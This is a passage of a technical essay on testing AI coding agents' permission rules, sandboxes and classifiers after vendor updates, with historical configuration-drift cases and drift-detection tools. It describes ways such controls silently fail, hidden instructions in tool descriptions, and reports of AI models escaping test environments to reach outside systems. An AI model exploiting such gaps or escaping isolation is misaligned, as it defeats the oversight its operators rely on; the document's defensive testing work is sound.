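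The 7,800 figure refers to forks, which are copies of a project's code that other developers can change. Cashdollar tested 1,000 of them. He told SecurityWeek that only 36 seemed not to be vulnerable, and that a slight change to his attack worked on most of those. Security Boulevard's *JQuery File Upload Flaw Highlights Security Challenges with Code Reuse* (2018) gives a similar count of 970 vulnerable forks.

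The figure of about 7,500 counts forks on GitHub, so it does not show how many websites were open to attack. Duo reported that many forks had been idle for years, and Cashdollar acknowledged that nobody could tell which ones were in use on live sites. A single fork could also run on many sites, and one was part of a ready-made Docker image. The count leaves out developers who copied the code without forking it. Tschan's fix could not reach everyone, because the owner of each copy had to apply it separately. In August 2026, nearly eight years after the disclosure, the vulnerability record gained links to two reports in another project, RichFilemanager.

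### Facebook, Salesforce and Kubernetes

Three shorter cases show other ways in which a vendor's change can override or disable a customer's rule.

Facebook lets people choose who can see each post and normally suggests the audience they used last. In May 2018, while building a way to feature items on a profile, Facebook introduced a bug that changed the suggestion to "public" for 14 million users. Anyone who posted without checking the audience could make a post meant for friends public. The bug began on 18 May, and Facebook disclosed it on 7 June, after changing the affected posts back from public.

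This was a server-side change to a default that should have followed each user's earlier choice. Users could have noticed the change because the audience was visible beside every new post, but people who have used the same audience for years have little reason to look. Restoring a post's privacy also does not undo the views it has already had.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, altered the stored permissions themselves. On 17 May 2019, it ran a database script that gave users at some organisations much broader access to their employer's data than their administrators had granted. The affected organisations used, or had once used, its marketing product Pardot. The extra access went to the customers' staff, unlike the permission that AWS added by mistake for its own support systems.

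Salesforce changed c in the formula, so this was configuration drift caused by the vendor. An administrator could have detected it by comparing the permissions in force with a saved copy.

Salesforce responded by blocking access to the servers that held affected customers' data. This choice to fail closed caused a long outage, which also locked out customers whose permissions were correct. Salesforce then removed the excess permissions, and some administrators had to rebuild legitimate ones.

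Kubernetes developers deliberately removed an enforcement component, PodSecurityPolicy, from their open-source system for running software across many machines. Administrators had used it to block programs that requested dangerous privileges, such as control over the machine they ran on. The developers considered it confusing and hard to use safely. They announced its retirement with version 1.21 in April 2021 and removed it in version 1.25 in August 2022.

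The replacement doesn't read the old policies. Administrators have to assign a security level to each group of programs or set one for the whole system, and without either, the replacement permits everything. An administrator who upgraded without preparing could then have a working system that accepted programs the old policies would have refused. The developers gave 16 months' notice, far more than for any of the default changes in agent clients described above, but it helped only administrators who read it and completed the migration before upgrading.

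### How often developers change configuration

These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they don't show how common such changes are. *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (Zhang et al., ICSE 2021) gives a better idea of how often developers change configuration. It covers two and a half years of development in HDFS, HBase, Spark and Cassandra, four open-source systems that store or process large amounts of data. In that time, developers made 1,178 configuration-related code changes, an average of about ten a month per system.

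That total doesn't measure how often controls were weakened, because it includes new settings, changed defaults and changes to the code that checks settings. Many of the settings also concern speed or storage rather than access. All four systems are server systems, whose administrators often choose when to upgrade. The study supports the modest conclusion that settings and the code behind them change all the time in large systems, so a customer can't assume that a settings file written last year still has the same effect.

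### Where the comparison with agent clients holds

The closest match to `AllowOverride None` is the managed setting that makes Claude Code ignore developers' own permission rules, even deny rules. A developer who puts a deny rule in a project's shared file is in much the same position as Tschan, because the rule works on her machine but has no effect for a colleague whose organisation has turned on that setting.

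Similarly to the older case, developers lost prohibitions when Anthropic's software stopped reading the `autoMode` block in a project's local file. When software stops trusting a file, it usually drops the restrictions the file sets along with the permissions it grants.

Tests can mislead agent developers in the same way they misled Tschan. A developer may test her rules on a laptop where the sandbox works and the managed settings have loaded, then run the agent in a fresh container where one of them is missing. Before version 2.1.163 of Claude Code, the managed rules could be missing in this way.

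The comparison is weaker on timing. Apache administrators installed new versions themselves, and several years passed between some of the important ones. Agent clients can change several times a week, and vendors can also alter the clients' behaviour from a server. Facebook and Salesforce are closer comparisons because their customers could not postpone changes. Frequent releases also let a vendor fix a fault within days, as Anthropic did with its check on email addresses, whereas the upload flaw lasted for years.

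Agent clients can also ask a person for approval, which Apache cannot do. If an update makes a rule stricter, the user often learns of the change from a new prompt, but if it makes the rule looser, a prompt disappears, which is much harder to notice. When an agent runs unattended, no user is there to see a new prompt either.

The failures also cause harm differently. A stranger had to find a vulnerable upload page and send it a harmful file. An agent already has the user's privileges and makes requests all day, so a missing rule can matter without any attacker. If one command fails, the agent may also try another that has the same effect. But an agent may go months without attempting the action that a broken rule should block. Cashdollar needed only one upload to show that a server was vulnerable, because the server treated the same request the same way each time. A deterministic deny rule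 can be tested just as clearly, but auto mode's classifier may allow an action once and block it the next time.

Outsiders could work out what had happened at Apache because its code and discussions are public. They can still find the November 2010 commit and see the single line that changed. They can do the same for an open-source agent such as OpenCode, but not for the server behind a commercial agent, so customers had to rely on Microsoft's account of the Copilot fault CW1226324.

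## Testing the controls after every update

Even without access to a vendor's servers, customers can observe what their agent can and can't do. After an update, they can run probes, which are harmless test actions with known correct outcomes, and check whether the new version allows and blocks the same actions as the old one.

### Why reading the settings file is not a test

The policy an agent enforces depends on both the values the customer pinned in the settings file and the code that reads them. For example, an empty list of allowed domains can have opposite effects in different agents. In Snowflake's coding agent, an empty `allowedDomains` list lets sandboxed commands reach every website the customer hasn't denied, according to Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can't reach any website at first, and the client asks about each new one, according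 to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

Some configuration lines look like restrictions but have no effect. Claude Code accepts the deny rule `Grep(docs/**)`, but its search tool can still search the `docs` folder because it checks file paths only against Read and Edit rules. Anthropic notes that Claude Code also ignores `.claudeignore` files, so users have to move any entries there into Read deny rules.

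A correct rule can also fail in a particular version. According to Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates*, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.260 discarded file rules whose path contained parentheses, so the agent could write to folders that should have been read-only. A deny rule for a folder called `Finance (2024)` would have looked right to a reviewer, but Claude Code would have ignored it.

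Sometimes the client reads a different settings file from the one the reviewer checked. The `--setting-sources` startup flag restricts which settings files Claude Code loads, but it did not apply to the sandbox's file limits until a fix described in Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026).

### A validation run, step by step

1. List the guarantees. Each should describe what the agent can or can't do, such as "the agent can't read anything in `secrets`", and not what the file contains.
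2. Write two probes for each guarantee, one that the client must stop and a similar one that must succeed.
3. Build a disposable environment with the team's real settings, its usual operating system and the same type of account, but with fake secrets.
4. Run every probe on the version now in use and record the outcomes.
5. Restore the environment to its original state, install the new version and run the probes again.
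6. Compare the two sets of outcomes with each other and with the expected ones. If any outcome differs, hold the update until someone has found out why.

The probe that must succeed helps catch false passes. If the test machine has no network connection, every attempt to reach a forbidden host fails, so the control seems to work. But an attempt to reach a permitted host also fails, which shows that the test result is unreliable.

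These probes also catch updates that make a rule too strict. On 2 September 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.259 of Claude Code, which applied Read deny rules to more of the files named in shell commands. For customers with the rule `Read(./**/build/**)`, the client then blocked `npm run build`, an ordinary command for building a project. Ishikawa reports that Anthropic withdrew the change the next day. A team whose probes included its own build command would have held back version 2.1.259.

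Version 2.1.214 narrowed the allow rule `Edit(src/**)`, which now covers only the `src` folder directly inside the current folder. Classmethod (2026) warned that developers who keep several projects in one repository might see more prompts and need to write `Edit(**/src/**)` instead. A deny rule written the same way still covers `src` folders at any depth.

In the notation of the first section, let P be the set of probes and E_v(a) the outcome of action a under version v. The run looks for

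Δ = {a ∈ P : E_old(a) ≠ E_new(a)}

and holds the update if Δ is not empty. The expected outcomes help to explain a difference:

| Old version | New version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | the update weakened the control or blocked legitimate work |
| wrong | correct | the update repaired a fault that affected earlier sessions |
| wrong | wrong | the fault is older than the update, or the probe is badly written |

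The last case leaves Δ empty, so comparing the versions with each other is not enough. Teams also hold an update that repairs a fault, but usually only until they have checked that no script relied on the fault, because a long delay would leave it in place. Version 2.1.259, for instance, also fixed a fault that let Claude Code start without an organisation's managed settings when it couldn't parse them. Teams that held the update to protect their builds went without that fix for a day.

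The probes in P cover a tiny part of what an agent can do. An empty Δ shows only that the update didn't change the outcomes of these probes, so how reassuring it is depends on which probes were chosen.

### Eight pairs of probes

Suppose the developer from the first section keeps her five lines, and her team adds several controls. It pins Manual mode, turns on the sandbox with ordinary permission prompts, and restricts commands to one host, A, through managed settings that block all others. It sets `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, lets the agent edit `src` but not `Finance (2024)`, and allows the read tools of the `tickets` server by exact name. These pairs would cover the main guarantees:

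| Control | The client must stop this | This must succeed | A difference may mean that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files, through the file tool | read `secrets/canary.txt`, directly and through a link | read `README.md` | the deny rule matches fewer paths |
| Files, through a program | a Python script opens `secrets/canary.txt` | the same script opens `README.md` | the sandbox no longer receives the rule |
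| Edits | edit a file in `Finance (2024)` | edit `src/app.js` | the client skips a rule or reads it more narrowly |
| Commands | `git push origin main`, to a dummy repository | `npm test` | the client splits or matches commands differently |
| Network hosts | `curl` to host B | `curl` to host A | the host list has a new meaning |
| Tools | `update_ticket`, on a test server | `get_ticket`, on the same server | a rule matches more tools, or a tool has a new name |
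| Approval mode | edit `notes.txt`, in two new sessions | read `README.md` in each | the starting mode has changed |
| Missing sandbox | start the client on a machine without the sandbox software | start it on a machine with the software | the client fails open |

The push, the `update_ticket` call and the edit of `notes.txt` should each trigger a prompt. If the Python script or `curl` triggers one, the test program should approve it so that only the sandbox can stop the action.

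The first two pairs use the same file because the agent can reach it in two ways. According to the University of Vermont's guidance, the built-in file tools and the shell have separate controls, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other. *A Deny Read Bug in Claude Code's Bubblewrap Sandbox*, by a user called impactaky, describes experiments showing that rules against reading files did not work in the sandbox on Linux. A probe that used only the Read tool would probably have missed this fault, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.40.

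Host B must be a working server that the test machine can reach when the sandbox is off. If the server is down, the probe would pass even if the sandbox blocked nothing. The approval-mode pair needs two sessions because when Anthropic made auto mode the default, it exempted the first session after an upgrade.

The sandbox has its own approval setting, which can alter the fourth pair even without an update. In auto-allow mode, commands run inside the sandbox without a prompt, and ask rules apply only to commands that can't run there. If Claude Code can run a push inside the sandbox, the push might go ahead despite the ask rule, so the test has to copy both the team's rules and its sandbox mode.

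The last pair tests whether `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` works when Bubblewrap, the program that Claude Code's sandbox uses on Linux, is missing. An operating system upgrade can also disable the sandbox because, according to Anthropic, the default security policy of Ubuntu 24.04 and later stops Bubblewrap from setting up the isolation it needs.

### Sending the action to the control itself

A probe should send the action to the program that enforces the limit. Asking the agent to read `secrets/canary.txt` and counting a refusal as a pass would be simpler, but if the model declines to make the call, the client never checks the rule, and the next model might not decline.

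Codex has two commands for testing its controls. `codex execpolicy check` takes a rule file and a command, and reports the strictest matching decision and the rules that produced it, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. `codex sandbox` runs a chosen command under the operating system's limits. Neither test uses a model. In *Codex CLI Security Testing Tools*, Vaughan (2026) describes earlier policy testing as slow, expensive and unpredictable, and values these commands because they work offline and give the same answer every time.

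Codex rules can also contain their own tests. A rule's author can list example commands that the rule should and should not match, and Codex checks them whenever it loads the rules file. If an update changes whether a rule matches one of those examples, the check should fail the next time Codex starts.

The examples should include different ways of writing the same command. Codex splits a simple script such as `git add . && git push` into separate commands before it applies the rules. If the script contains a redirection, a variable or a wildcard, Codex treats the whole script as one shell call. A rule that forbids commands beginning with `git push` would presumably not match `git push > log.txt`, so the outcome would depend on Codex's other settings.

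A test command can itself change between versions. OpenAI documents forms such as `codex sandbox linux`, while Vaughan's examples from May leave out the operating system. If a test script used a form that the installed version doesn't accept, the command would fail and the script might record the failure as a block. The paired probe would also fail, which would reveal the error.

Anthropic's `srt` command runs a program inside the same kind of sandbox that Claude Code uses. Anthropic describes it as a way to contain the whole client or a separate MCP server. Because `srt` reads its own settings file, a test with it can show that the operating system enforces a limit, but not that Claude Code passes on the team's rules correctly.

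To test the permission rules, a team can replace the model with a script. Companies that route Claude Code through their own gateway use the variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to set where the client sends model requests. A small test server at that address could answer with a fixed tool call, which the client should treat like one from a model. This method suits allow, ask and deny rules, but is less suitable for auto mode, which handles some calls differently behind a gateway.

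The alternative is to use a real model and record each stage. A hook can log the tool call before the client checks the rules, and an application built on the Agent SDK can register a function that receives any call needing approval. The test can then distinguish four outcomes:

- The action ran, and its effect is visible, for example in a changed file.
- The client asked for approval.
- The client blocked the call without asking.
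- The model made no call, so the probe has no result and the test has to repeat it.

The last outcome is normal for a deny rule that contains only a tool's name, because such a rule hides the tool from the model. The team can check the list of tools that the client sends to the model, or use the scripted server to request the hidden tool anyway.

A test that uses `--permission-prompts none` can't distinguish a rule that blocks a call from one that triggers a prompt. Anthropic added this flag in version 2.1.259 for unattended runs, and it makes the client deny every call that would have raised a prompt. If an update weakened a deny rule so that it only triggered a prompt, the test would show the same denial before and after the update, but a developer working interactively would see the prompt and might approve the call.

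### The environment for the probes

Some probes will succeed when they should have failed, so the files, repository and ticket server should be copies with no real data, and the team should delete the machine afterwards. Using a clean copy for each version also prevents approvals saved during the first run from affecting the second.

The test also has to use the same kind of account as the team's developers. If the machine has no managed settings and the session uses an API key, a Claude Code mod can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block. With managed settings or a company login, the deny rule normally still blocks the call, according to Anthropic. A test run with a spare API key could therefore reveal a hole that doesn't exist in the developers' sessions.

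A probe can also fail because of differences between machines. On Linux, the runtime behind `srt` grants write access only to folders that already exist, so a probe that succeeds on every developer's laptop may fail on a fresh machine. Creating those folders in advance removes the difference.

The team must also test whether the environment where it runs the probes is isolated. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had accessed three organisations' systems during security tests, according to Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*. The models used an internet connection that the test environment was not supposed to have. In a separate case in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after exploiting a vulnerability to get internet access.

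Neither incident resulted from an update that changed a default. The incidents also don't show that a customer's permission rules failed, because both companies said they had run the evaluations without some of the safeguards in their products. The Anthropic case shows what can happen when people assume that a test machine is isolated. Before the first probe, a team can test the isolation by sending a request from inside the environment to an outside server that the team controls, then checking that server's log to see whether the request arrived.

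### ACTESTs

A team that writes its own probes will cover only the failures it has thought of. Chengcheng Xiang developed a way to generate much larger sets of probes for web servers and similar software, described in *Detecting Access Control Misconfigurations with Change Validation* (2021). The resulting test programs, called ACTESTs, show an administrator which requests a configuration change would newly allow or deny.

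An ACTEST starts from the original program, so its access decisions come from the real code, not a model of it. Xiang's tool runs the program in a container with a separate network and limits on processor time and memory. The container can read the organisation's real data, but if the program tries to change a file, the system copies the file and changes the copy instead.

The tool then needs requests to test. It can replay old ones from the server's access logs, or the administrator can tell it where to find the users, the files or pages, and the possible actions, and it generates every combination of the three. It sends each request to the program under both the old and the new configuration and reports every request whose result differs. If a change opens access to a whole folder, the report groups the files so that the administrator doesn't have to read thousands of lines.

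Running the whole program for every request would take a long time, so Xiang also removed code unrelated to access. To find that code, he ran the same request under two configurations, one that allowed it and one that denied it. Code that ran only when the request was allowed mostly does the work that follows the last access check, such as reading a large file. Developers still have to review what was removed, because the method may remove a check by mistake.

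That review matters because, in some systems, the part of the program that carries out a request also contains access checks. A cruder version removed that entire part. It detected none of the 930 access changes Xiang introduced in Wikipedia's software and about half of those on three university websites. The careful version detected all of them. A test of an agent client could fail in the same way if it replaced part of the client's own enforcement code.

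Xiang tested 193 public Docker images (ready-made packages of software and settings) of five popular web systems, including WordPress and MediaWiki. He used each system's official image as the old configuration and other people's images as new configurations. Using ACTESTs, he found 874 kinds of access that the official images denied and the others allowed. He classified 168 of these, in 72 images, as vulnerabilities. He counted a case only if other systems or public databases already treated the same type of access as a vulnerability, so the real number may be higher.

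In one MediaWiki image, an extension had added a test page that let strangers run code on the server. In a Drupal image, the owner had blocked access to database files ending in `sql`, but anyone could still access a compressed copy ending in `.sql.gz`. Xiang reported 135 of the vulnerabilities to people he could contact. By the time he wrote, they had confirmed 25 and fixed 19.

This experiment compared different configurations, whereas a team testing an agent update keeps its configuration the same and compares versions. In both cases, testers can send the same requests to each configuration or version and list the differences. But the experiment's 168 cases do not measure how often updates weaken controls.

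The choice of requests had a large effect in a further experiment, in which Xiang introduced changes into copies of five real systems:

| System | Changes in access | Found by replaying logs | Found by generating all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's software | 930 | 739 | 930 |
| A company's web proxy | 4,861 | 0 | 4,861 |
| A course website | 303 | 242 | 303 |
| A research centre's website | 710 | 106 | 710 |
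| A research group's website | 178 | 19 | 178 |

The company's log covered only 1.4 days, and none of its requests involved what had changed. An agent's history has a similar weakness. Codex can export a record of each tool call and whether Codex or the user approved it, and a team could turn that record into probes. The record is good for finding updates that interrupt normal work, but it contains few forbidden actions because a well-behaved agent seldom attempts any.

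For an agent's file tools, network hosts and MCP tools, a team can generate combinations much as Xiang did. It can't do so for shell commands, because the same command can be written in unlimited ways. The best it can do is test several forms of each important command and rely on the sandbox for the rest.

### Testing a classifier

Suppose auto mode's classifier, whose answers can vary, has a 7% chance of missing a particular attack each time. If a team runs the attack once on each version, the two results will differ with probability 2 × 0.07 × 0.93, or about 13%, even if nothing has changed. With ten such attacks, the rule "hold the update if any outcome differs" would hold about three in four updates that left the classifier unchanged. Testing this type of control therefore requires running each attack many times on both versions and comparing the miss rates.

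A run without failures sets only an upper limit on the failure rate. The test of auto mode against hidden instructions, described earlier, had no successful attacks in 720 attempts. If each attack has an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^720 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.0042, or 0.42%

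A quick approximation is 3/n, which gives the same figure here.

But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If a model that resists a scenario once always resists it, the repetitions add no information and n is only 72:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1%

The right bound probably lies between these two. If the results of repeating a scenario have a correlation of ρ, the test is equivalent to roughly 720 / (1 + 9ρ) independent attempts. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 131 attempts and a bound of 2.3%. Every attempt had the same result, so ρ can't be estimated from the data. All these bounds assume that future attacks resemble the 72 scenarios.

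Comparing two versions takes more trials. Suppose the old classifier misses 7% of attacks and the team wants to notice if the new one misses 12%, the two rates from Apollo Research's pilot. The usual formula gives the number of attacks to run on each version:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ = 1.960 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and z₂ = 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the test's power). With p₁ = 0.07 and p₂ = 0.12:

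n = 7.85 × (0.0651 + 0.1056) / 0.0025 ≈ 536

That makes about 1,070 trials in all. The number depends heavily on the size of the change:

| Miss rate rises from 7% to | Trials on each version |
|---|---|
| 9% | 2,885 |
| 12% | 536 |
| 17% | 162 |
| 30% | 41 |

A team that runs 50 attacks on each version would have only about a 14% chance of noticing the rise to 12%. It would probably notice if the classifier stopped working altogether, and detecting that may be a reasonable goal for a small company.

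Running the same attacks on both versions can reduce the number of attacks needed, because only those with different results matter. If 6.5% of all the attacks get past only the new version and 1.5% get past only the old one, the net rise is again five points, and the formula for paired results requires about 250 attacks. These should be 250 different attacks, since repeating a few would cause the same problem as with the 72 scenarios.

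The tests also need to include ordinary commands. A classifier that blocks more attacks may also block more legitimate work, but it would still score better on a test made up only of attacks.

Even if the classifier has a low miss rate over many trials, that doesn't guarantee it will block an action every time. Anthropic describes it as a control on single actions, not an isolation boundary. If an action must never happen, a deny rule or the sandbox should block it, and a single failed probe of either one proves a fault.

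### The NIST standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt. Under control CM-4(2), after a system changes, including through a vendor's update, the organisation must verify that the affected controls are in place, work as intended and produce the desired result. Under the related control CM-4(1), the organisation analyses the change in a separate test environment before it reaches the working system.

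Under control SI-6, the organisation chooses which security functions to verify and when, for example at every start or once a month. It also has to decide who receives an alert if a check fails and whether the system should then shut down, restart or do something else. Because scheduled checks don't depend on a known change, they can also catch changes that arrive without a new version number.

NIST recommends CM-4(2) for systems whose failure would do at least moderate harm, but SI-6 and CM-4(1) only for systems whose failure would do severe harm. None of the three controls specifies how many probes to run or what an AI agent's security functions are.

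NIST has started to fill that gap with control overlays, which adapt the catalogue to a particular technology. Two of the five proposed overlays concern agents. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes one for single agents that make decisions and act with limited human supervision, and another for several agents working together. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025, but the only detailed text so far is an annotated outline from January 2026, which covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications.

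NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The "SI" in SI-6 is older and stands for System and Information Integrity. Until the agent overlays appear, an organisation has to decide for itself how to apply these controls to an agent client.

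### The cost of testing

The obvious objection to testing the controls after every update is that agent software changes too fast for any team to investigate every changelog entry. Versions 2.1.259 and 2.1.260 of Claude Code came out on consecutive days in September 2026 with 103 entries between them. Ishikawa counts 58 fixes, 20 improvements, 13 new features, 7 security changes, 4 breaking changes and 1 documentation change. Anthropic's changelog has seven more dated lists between 30 October and 10 November.

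Teams also tend to leave slow tests out of the update process. Pan, in *The LLM SDK Upgrade Tax*, describes a team that automatically installed minor updates to a vendor's code library if they passed a four-minute test. The larger evaluation, which used a real model and cost money, ran at night on a different version of the library. That evaluation scored 96.4%, above the required 95%, while the new version was causing one in twenty responses to fail in production. This is one writer's anecdote, but the pattern is believable because few teams would pay for a long evaluation at every small update.

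The probes for fixed rules take much less time because they need no model. A script can run eight pairs on two versions, little more than 32 actions, in minutes. Setting up the environment and the scripted server takes longer, but the team only has to do it once. Xiang's much larger tests finished in under ten minutes on four of his five systems and took 1.2 hours on the fifth.

A short run consists of the eight pairs on the team's most common type of machine. A full run repeats them on every operating system, account type and permission mode in use, adds different ways of writing the important commands, and replays recent tool calls. The changelog can help to choose between them:

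| What has changed | Run |
|---|---|
| Only display, speed, prices or the availability of a model | short |
| Permission rules, modes, hooks, the sandbox or managed settings | full |
| A new tool, connector or MCP server | full, with new probes for its actions |
| The classifier, its model or the information it receives | full, plus the statistical test |
| The operating system or the sandbox software | full |
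| The team's own settings | full |
| Unclear, such as "bug fixes and reliability improvements" | full |

The 10 November list has only one entry, about a faster mode on Google's cloud, so it needs only a short run. The 9 November list changes how mods run and how the client checks copy and move commands, so it needs a full run. The 6 November list changes the server's part in auto mode, so teams that use that mode would also need the statistical test.

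Sorting releases by changelog avoids few full test runs. Anthropic mentions permissions, managed settings or auto mode in six of the seven lists from those twelve days, so a team that installed every release would need six full runs. A team can avoid more runs by testing only the versions it adopts. If it updates once a week, it can compare its current version with the new one and skip testing the versions in between. It should still read the changelog entries for the skipped versions, because the new version normally includes their changes.

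If even that is too much, the short run is the part to keep, because a changelog lists only what the vendor knows about and chooses to mention. A team can also start with the two or three guarantees whose failure would do the most harm. A developer with production passwords on her laptop could sensibly start with the two pairs on `secrets` and the one for a missing sandbox.

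## Detecting changes that arrive without a new version

A team can test its controls after every update only if it knows that an update has happened, and some changes leave the client's version number the same. A vendor can alter a service on its own servers, where faults such as the Copilot one can go unannounced for days. The operator of an MCP server can add a tool overnight. A developer who answers a prompt with "don't ask again" can save an allow rule that nobody reviews.

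A team can detect these changes in two main ways. It can compare the settings in force with an approved copy, or use a log to work out which actions the client has been allowing and blocking.

### Comparing the settings with an approved copy

The comparison has seven steps:

1. Export the effective settings from every layer, including managed settings, startup flags and environment variables that affect permissions. Add each MCP server's reply to a `tools/list` request, made with a developer's own account because the reply can depend on who asks.
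2. Keep the fields that affect what the agent may do, and drop the rest, such as timestamps and colours.
3. Write the result in canonical form, a fixed layout in which equal settings always produce identical text.
4. Compute a hash, a short fingerprint of that text. With the common function SHA-256, two different texts practically never have the same hash.
5. Compare the hash with that of the approved copy, and stop if they match.
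6. If they differ, compare the two copies field by field.
7. Classify each difference by how much it matters, then approve the new value or restore the old one.

Step 6 alone would find the same differences, but the hash saves work when there are many machines. Each machine sends only 64 characters, and the team fetches the full settings only from machines with an unexpected hash.

The right canonical form depends on the product. RFC 8785, a standard for canonical JSON, sorts the names in an object but keeps the order of a list. In Claude Code, the order of rules within a deny list doesn't matter, so a team can sort the list first to avoid false alarms. In OpenCode, the last matching rule applies, so sorting the rules would hide a reordering that changes the outcome.

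Suppose the approved copy for the `tickets` server lists its four read tools. If the operator adds `update_ticket`, the next export has a different hash, and the field comparison shows the new tool. If the operator renames a tool, the comparison shows one tool removed and another added, so the team can check whether any deny rule still uses the old name.

### KYA and AgentRiskBOM

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source program from the company Veldt Labs that makes this comparison for AI agents. The program, also called KYA ("Know Your Agents"), uses SHA-256 to hash a fixed list of fields, including the system prompt, the model, the permitted and denied tools, the access level and the degree of human oversight. Quadri counts 18 fields, but the published list has 19. Because the list is explicit, an auditor can see exactly what the program monitors.

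When the hash changes, KYA looks up the approved definition, lists the changed fields and sends them to a person for review. For each version, it stores when the change happened and when the database recorded it. A long gap between the two times can reveal a wrong clock or a backdated entry. Restoring an old version creates a new entry, so the history stays complete.

Quadri names three kinds of drift that the hash can't detect. A provider may change how its model behaves, a tool may return different data, or the documents an agent searches may change. The hash can't detect changes to the enforcement code either.

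KYA also records the approval mode of each run. An agent whose definition requires some human oversight may run without it 90% of the time, and comparing the definition with the recorded modes would reveal this. The same gap can appear in Claude Code when a developer switches out of a pinned Manual mode, which leaves her settings file and its hash unchanged.

The evaluation of KYA's drift detection is limited. Quadri ran it as one of nine phases in a test on four database systems, and it passed on all four. The feature therefore works with those databases, but Quadri reports no detection rate or false-alarm count. A detection rate would mean little for the hash itself, because the hash changes whenever a listed field changes. It would be more useful to know how many harmful changes in real agents affect those fields.

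Dutta and Moharir (2026) point out in *AgentRiskBOM* that an agent's authority can grow while its code and model appear unchanged, for example when it gets broader credentials or a new tool that writes data. They propose a versioned record of what the agent has authority to do, modeled on the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. The record covers each tool's source, permissions and risk level, as well as the scope of the agent's credentials, its memory, approval rules and logging. It can also hold a hash of each tool's description.

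The researchers tested their comparison program on records they wrote for 13 open-source agents, including Aider, OpenHands and AutoGPT. They made up to three random changes to each record, such as adding a tool, removing an approval rule or turning off logging. The program found all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the changes were made in the fields that the program compares. Dutta and Moharir say that it shows complete detection only for changes the record can represent, and that the method depends on accurate declarations. If an operator adds `update_ticket` and nobody updates the record, the comparison won't detect the change. A team that uses such a record should therefore generate the tool section from the servers' actual replies.

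### Sorting the differences

A comparison can produce more differences than anyone will read. If 200 developers each saved two new allow rules a week, the team would have 400 differences to review, most of them harmless.

Cloud administrators have the same problem with Terraform, a program that sets up servers and networks from a written description. Terraform can list every difference between the description and the real system, but it doesn't rank them. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, presents tfdrift, a tool that ranks these differences in four levels. Its rules assign a level based on the type of resource and the attribute that changed. If several attributes of one resource change, the resource gets the highest of their levels. Administrators can also list expected changes for the tool to ignore.

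An agent's settings could use the same levels. The right-hand column below is a suggestion, not part of tfdrift:

| Level | Cloud changes in tfdrift | Possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | network rules, access policies, public access | a deny rule disappears, the sandbox is off, an allow rule covers a whole interpreter |
| High | computing capacity, database versions, storage encryption | a new tool that writes or sends data, a new network host |
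| Medium | anything that no rule mentions | the same |
| Low | tags, labels, descriptions | display settings |

Descriptions need a higher level for agents than for cloud systems, where they are notes for staff. An agent's model reads the descriptions of its tools and may follow instructions hidden there.

Bhagvanthakur tested tfdrift in a trial environment on Amazon's cloud with more than 150 Terraform workspaces and 847 resources. The test introduced 62 changes: 8 to security, 11 to operations, 9 to labels and similar data, and 34 from automatic scaling. Reporting only the top two levels cut the alerts by 73%, from 62 to 17. Ignoring expected changes as well reduced them to 12.

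Bhagvanthakur reports that 94% of security changes remained visible, but the count was seven out of eight, or 87.5%. The missing change was to the software version that runs a cloud function, which tfdrift had rated Medium. Bhagvanthakur warns that eight events are too few for a reliable estimate. The 73% reduction also depends on the mix of changes in the test. More than two thirds of them involved labels or automatic scaling, and a company with less of this noise would see a smaller reduction.

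In the trial, 80% of the workspaces could not be scanned at first because files with variables were missing. After Bhagvanthakur added a way to find these files, 15% of scans still failed. A drift check for agents should raise an alert when an export fails, because otherwise a missing result could be mistaken for no change.

### Inferring the rules from a log

The second approach uses a system's logs instead of its settings. In *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues present P-DIFF, a 2019 program that infers access rules from the logs and reports when a rule seems to have changed. Each log entry needs a time, the person or program making the request, the object, the action and the result. Six of the nine server programs they examined recorded all of this by default or as an option.

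P-DIFF has no special support for AI agents, but a tool-call log has a similar form. Suppose an unattended agent runs in `dontAsk` mode, so that the client either runs a call or refuses it. The log for four days contains these attempts to use the Read tool:

| Day | File | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | `secrets/a.txt` | denied |
| Monday | `src/app.js` | allowed |
| Tuesday | `secrets/b.txt` | denied |
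| Tuesday | `src/util.js` | allowed |
| Wednesday | `secrets/a.txt` | allowed |
| Wednesday | `src/app.js` | allowed |
| Thursday | `secrets/b.txt` | allowed |

P-DIFF first splits each path into its folders, so that it can find rules for a whole folder. It then puts the entries in order of time and counts how often the result changes from one entry to the next. With 0 for denied and 1 for allowed, the results are y₁ to yₙ, and the count is

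CC = |y₂ − y₁| + |y₃ − y₂| + … + |yₙ − yₙ₋₁|

The log above gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, so CC = 3.

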